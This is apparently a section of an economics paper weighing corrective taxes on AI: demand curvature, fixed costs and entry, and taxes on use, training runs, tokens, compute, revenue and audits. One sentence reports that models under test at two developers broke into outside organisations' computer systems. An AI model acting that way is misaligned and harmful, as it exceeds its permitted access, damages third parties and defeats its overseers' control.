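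The average harm per developer can misstate how much harm a tax avoids by driving one out. In a comment on an Effective Altruism forum, Lester argues that the first company to train a model at a new level of capability adds the most risk, and later ones add less. Suppose the leader causes 70 units of harm and three followers cause 10 each. The average is 25, but a tax that drives out one follower avoids only 10. The tax could avoid more if followers make the leader hurry, but rivalry doesn't always have that effect. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two developers that choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. In that model, competition can reduce the return on greater capability.

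A tax prevents no harm if, for example, untaxed rivals replace half of the use it discourages and their models are twice as dangerous, perhaps because users can remove the safeguards. Open-weight models are the obvious candidates for such substitution, although customers on OpenRouter were slow to switch to them despite far lower prices.

Only benefits that nobody pays for, such as research that rivals can copy, should be subtracted from the harm. If a unit of use does 20 of harm and brings 5 of these benefits, the calculation should use 15. Goldstein and Salib cite the economists Aghion and Howitt on how monopoly power can encourage innovation, and warn that action against AI firms' market power could raise prices in the long run. A tax that lowers the expected reward for a better model raises the same concern.

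### What large fixed costs do

When harm is proportional to use, the curvature rule sets the tax at marginal damage minus ε/2 times the fixed cost per unit. Under free entry, fixed cost per unit is the same share of the price as fixed costs are of revenue. If that share is 60 per cent, the tax should exceed marginal damage by 30 per cent of the price when ε = −1, and fall short of it by 45 per cent of the price when ε = 1.5. If demand is linear, the tax should equal marginal damage, whatever the share.

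Curvature therefore determines the sign of the gap, and fixed costs affect its size. Anthropic's fixed costs were between 36 and 70 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If that share stayed the same under a tax, the gap would be 18 to 35 per cent of the price in the concave case and 27 to 53 per cent in the convex case.

The next table shows what this means for the tax. Before any tax, four firms charge 100 per unit, of which 40 covers unit cost and 60 covers fixed costs. The three demand curves have the same slope at that point and differ only in how they bend.

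| Harm per unit | Best tax, ε = −1 | Best tax, ε = 0 | Best tax, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | 10 | −30 |
| 100 | 120 | 100 | 47 |
| 1,000 | No sales | No sales | 751 |

When the harm is 10, the best policy is either a tax of nearly four times the harm or a subsidy of three times the harm, depending on the curvature of demand, which nobody has estimated. Where a subsidy would be best, a regulator that refused to subsidise would set the tax at zero. When the harm is 100, curvature still matters, but two of the three taxes are within a fifth of the harm. When the harm is 1,000, no buyer on the straight or concave demand curve values a unit as much as it costs society, so the best output is zero. On the convex curve a few buyers do, and the tax cuts use by about 90 per cent. These calculations allow fractions of a firm, which is a serious simplification here because the tax of 120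 leaves little more than one firm.

A researcher could easily get a more extreme answer by assuming that demand has a constant elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.4, the top of the range inferred from Anthropic's margins, ε would be 3.5, and the rule would set the tax below the harm by more than the entire price. As with cement, most of that result would come from the constant-elasticity assumption.

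### Taxing use, training runs or developers

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, survey the harms of AI and the taxes that might address them. They recommend charging close to the customer when harm grows with use, and close to production when the harm arises there and is hard to reverse. For example, when a customer uses a model to commit fraud, the harm comes from use, so a charge on use is suitable.

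Other harm arises before a developer sells anything. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. A tax on customers' use would not charge developers for such intrusions, and a developer that trained dangerous models without releasing them would pay no tax. A higher tax on use could reduce this harm by driving developers out of the market, but it would also raise the price of use unrelated to the tests.

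A charge on each developer targets this harm more directly and, like the earlier licence fee, also reduces excess entry. But careful and careless developers pay the same amount, as do developers that train one model a year and those that train ten. A charge per training run accounts for the number of runs. If it is the same for every run, though, developers have a reason to combine several small runs into a large one, which may be more dangerous. Making the charge rise with computing power removes that incentive, but it also taxes computing power spent on safety research.

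A regulator could in principle avoid these proxies by charging developers for the harm itself after it occurs. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) conclude that Pigouvian taxes on AI fall short when people disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers believe. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm and the regulator puts its probability at 1 per cent, so the expected harm is $100 million. A developer that puts the probability at 0.1 per cent expects a bill of only $10 million and takes too little care. The regulator could correct this by multiplying the bill by ten, but only if it knew what the developer believed. An earlier version of the paper (2023) also concludes that such taxes are hard to apply when limited liability protects developers. In this example, a developer worth $5 billion couldn't pay for the $10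 billion of harm.

Payment in advance helps with limited liability because it ensures that money is available, at least up to the amount paid. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) mentions a deposit that a developer would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period. Such a deposit also raises the cost of entry. If a developer deposits $10 billion that earns 5 per cent while its investors require 15 per cent, the deposit costs it $1 billion a year even if nothing goes wrong.

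### How existing proposals fit

The best-known proposal, considered by Korinek and Lockwood (2026) in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, is a tax on AI-generated tokens to raise revenue if AI displaces workers and income from labour shrinks. They would tax final consumers and exempt businesses, because taxing what businesses use in production makes production less efficient. They say they don't analyse how taxes could correct for social harms or existential risk. A tax on risk would have to drop the business exemption, since a company's AI agent can do as much damage as a consumer's chatbot.

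Tokens are also a poor measure of harm. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports David Friedman's objections to a token tax proposed by the investor Mark Cuban. A million tokens might produce spam or a valuable legal analysis, providers divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and Mandarin needs two to three times as many tokens as English. Friedman's point is about economic value, but it also applies to risk, because a short answer about a weapon can be more dangerous than a long novel.

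Brian Slesinsky, quoted in the blog post *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, suggests a tax aimed more closely at risk, a small charge on each call that a program makes to a language model. A program that runs a model in a loop would pay far more than a person chatting with one because it makes far more calls, and it doesn't wait for anyone to read each answer and decide whether to stop. The tax would still miss training and testing, and it would charge a harmless loop the same as a dangerous one.

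*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) instead proposes a tax equal to an AI system's revenue multiplied by a misalignment score, which measures how far the system departs from what humanity wants. The tax would range from nothing at a score of 0 to all of the system's revenue at a score of 1. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a score. But unlike a tax per unit, a tax on revenue takes part of the price increase a firm gets by holding back output, so the firm has less reason to hold back. Each firm also keeps less of its margin, so the market supports fewer firms.

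In the running example, where each unit does 20 of harm, a tax of 20 per unit gives welfare of 1,250 with five firms. A tax of about 42 per cent of revenue also collects 20 per unit, but it leaves four firms and raises welfare to about 1,372. The best rate is about 47 per cent, or 24 per unit, so a tax on revenue should exceed the harm here even though demand is linear. The drawback is that a safer model that sells for more is also taxed more, unless the rate falls as safety improves.

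A charge on compute works like a tax on use where it falls on serving customers, and much like a licence fee where it falls on training, except that a developer can reduce the training part by training less. A charge of 10 per cent on all of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 would have collected about $0.9 billion if Anthropic had changed nothing. About $0.24 billion of that, or 1.5 per cent of revenue, would have fallen on serving paying customers, and at least $0.59 billion on training, research and internal use. Korinek and Lockwood advise against relying on compute taxes for revenue while people remain the main consumers, because these taxes discourage investment, but a regulator worried about dangerous training runs would impose the charge in order to discourage some investment.

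Faivre and Cen also point out that a token tax covers the use of models but not the training of new ones. A charge on data-centre computing covers both, provided that it applies to companies that own their data centres. A tax on electricity would also cover both, but the rates proposed for environmental reasons are too low to affect risk. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour and estimates of up to 0.34 watt-hours for a typical query, which together imply a tax of about two thousandths of a cent per query.

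Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable allowances for AI computation to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete. The allowances would reward efficiency, which does not necessarily make AI safer. A developer that halves the computation behind each answer can sell twice as many answers with the same allowances, which may double the risk from use.

How a government hands out the allowances also affects entry. Bornstein and Bedi describe systems that give them away in proportion to past emissions or to current output. Under the first, established developers receive allowances free and newcomers have to buy theirs. If established firms also lose their allowances when they close, the scheme pays them to stay in business. Under the second, the allowances subsidise sales and support more firms. Auctioning allowances avoids both effects and brings the scheme closer to a tax.

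To address the risks of the largest models, Faivre and Cen consider a tax on unusually high profits, though they acknowledge that it would not price any particular harm. But such profits may only compensate investors for the chance of failure. If ten developers each spend 1 and only one succeeds, earning 10, a tax of 20 per cent on its profit of 9 leaves the group with a combined loss of 1.8, and fewer developers will enter. The tax therefore acts as a charge on entry, but only successful developers pay it, and the amount does not depend on how dangerous their models are. Korinek and Lockwood note that to leave normal returns untaxed, the government would have to treat losses and gains alike, which is difficult to arrange.

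Faivre and Cen don't choose between these instruments. For a corrective tax, they recommend a rate close to the harm from one more unit of the activity, and they don't adjust it for how the tax would change the number or size of firms.

### Audits as a cost of entry

Mandatory audits, such as those in Illinois's SB 315, are a compliance cost, which deters entry like a licence fee but raises no revenue.

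Suppose that every firm in the running example pays the tax of 20 and must also spend 44 on an audit. The audit cost drives out the fifth firm. Leaving aside any harm that the audits prevent, welfare falls from 1,250 to 1,152. A licence fee of 44 would instead raise welfare to 1,328.

The audits cost 176 in total but need to prevent only 98 of harm to be worthwhile, because the firm that leaves no longer spends its fixed cost of 100. A small audit needs to prevent harm equal to half its cost. With linear demand, adding 1 to each firm's fixed cost raises the price by 1/(2q), where q is each firm's output, so buyers lose half a unit of money for every firm in the market. Firms lose nothing in the long run because they break even with or without the audit. This calculation assumes that the tax already equals the harm from use and that excess entry is a real problem. If each developer offers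 something distinctive, the audit has to prevent more harm.

The fees themselves would probably not deter frontier developers. A $50 million audit would be less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's fixed costs for half a year, though a long delay to a new model could cost far more. The same $50 million might stop a small developer altogether. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* raises this concern about requiring a licence to release artificial general intelligence, since a start-up would face the same requirements as a very large company. Tsoy finds that strict safety rules raise safety but lower profits, and may lead the AI provider to leave the market.

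Exempting small developers from audits would, if their models are dangerous, encourage the entry that the regulator has most reason to discourage. An exemption threshold based on a model's capabilities would be better than one based on sales, because a small company can train a dangerous model before it has any customers.

Audits can also reveal how dangerous an AI system is. Guerreiro and his co-authors propose that the regulator first decide whether a new system needs a restricted trial, and then use the results to allow or refuse its release. In their model this achieves the best possible outcome, which a Pigouvian tax does not. The trial costs money regardless of later sales, but it gives the regulator a better estimate of harm, which can be worth much more than a precise adjustment for market structure.

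### When the harm estimate matters more

A regulator with a limited budget may have to choose between studying demand and studying harm. The welfare loss from setting the wrong tax grows roughly with the square of the error, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

The right adjustment depends on the curvature of demand, ε. Suppose fixed costs are 60 per cent of revenue and the regulator thinks ε is equally likely to be −1 or 1.5. The tax should be above the harm by 30 per cent of the price in the first case, and below it by 45 per cent in the second. If the regulator can't find out which is true, its best choice is to average the two and set the tax below the harm by 7.5 per cent of the price. That would eliminate only about 4 per cent of the expected loss from ignoring market structure, so the adjustment is hardly worth making until someone has estimated the curvature.

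Now suppose that the low, middle and high estimates of harm are equally likely, and that each is ten times the one before. The table compares the expected gain from learning the true harm with the expected gain from learning the true curvature.

| Low, middle and high estimates of harm, as a share of price | Which is worth more to learn? |
|---|---|
| 0.2%, 2% and 20% | Curvature, by about 18 times |
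| 0.84%, 8.4% and 84% | About equal |
| 2%, 20% and 200% | Harm, by nearly 6 times |

The uncertainty is a factor of 100 in every row. The rows differ in the size of the harm relative to the price, which matters because the adjustment for market structure depends on the price and not on the harm. If fixed costs were only 36 per cent of revenue, the break-even point would be where the highest estimate of harm is about half the price. The squared-error rule is only approximate for taxes this large, but it agrees with the earlier table, where curvature mattered most when the harm was 10 and hardly at all when it was 1,000.

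For AI, the answer depends heavily on how bad an accident could be. Suppose all the risk comes from use, and the yearly chance of a serious accident is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. If the accident would do $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is between $0.1 billion and $10 billion a year. That is at most about 9 per cent of the $110 billion that customers outside China spent on generative AI in the year to June 2026. In that case, whether the tax should be above or below estimated harm would depend more on the curvature of demand than on the exact probability.

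With these illustrative probabilities, an accident that would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly the size of the world economy according to Korinek and Vipra, has an expected harm of between $10 billion and $1 trillion. The top of that range is nine times what customers spent. A regulator that takes such accidents seriously should spend money on estimating their probability before it studies the shape of the demand curve. Faivre and Cen call estimates of catastrophic harm inherently speculative, and a regulator may never narrow the range to a factor of ten, let alone to the few per cent needed for a precise curvature adjustment.

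Even when curvature matters more, a regulator of AI risk may not want to act on it. If the harm is 2 per cent of the price and the adjustment is 30 per cent, nearly all of the tax would correct the number and size of firms. Competition policy or a licence fee could deal with those more directly. The adjustment is best suited to harms that are substantial relative to the price but still below it, in a market where researchers have measured how prices and firms respond in the long run.

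### The case for a higher tax and the case for a lower one

The case for a tax above the harm from use starts with testing and training, because each developer puts outsiders at risk before it has a customer. If the regulator has no separate charge for that risk, a tax on use is the only way to discourage an additional developer from entering. Even slightly concave demand would justify a higher tax still.

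For example, suppose the price is 100 at the best tax, and 50 of that covers fixed costs. Each unit of use does 10 of harm, and each developer's tests add another 10 of harm for every unit it sells. With ε = −0.5, the best tax is 35, three and a half times the harm from use. If developers can make a whole model safer with a single outlay, and the tax rewards them for doing so, the best tax could be higher still.

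The case for a lower tax starts with the small number of firms at the frontier. They have already raised the money for years of expansion, and much of their spending on data centres and training is sunk. If the tax wouldn't make any of them leave, it can't save fixed costs or prevent tests. It would only raise a price that already includes a wide margin and send some customers to untaxed models. With the same margin of 50 and the same harm of 10 per unit, the rule for a fixed number of firms gives a subsidy of 40, so a regulator that won't subsidise would set the tax on use at zero.

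The argument for a higher tax is much weaker if the regulator can charge developers directly for tests and training. In the example, the tax on use would fall from 35 to 22.5, and only concave demand, for which there is no evidence, would justify keeping it above the harm. The argument for a lower tax is more convincing over the next few years than over the next twenty, because over the longer period new developers will decide whether to enter and existing ones will decide whether to train another generation of models. It also holds only if the harm is small. If each unit of use did 200 of harm instead of 10, the same rule would give a tax of 150 instead of a subsidy of 40.
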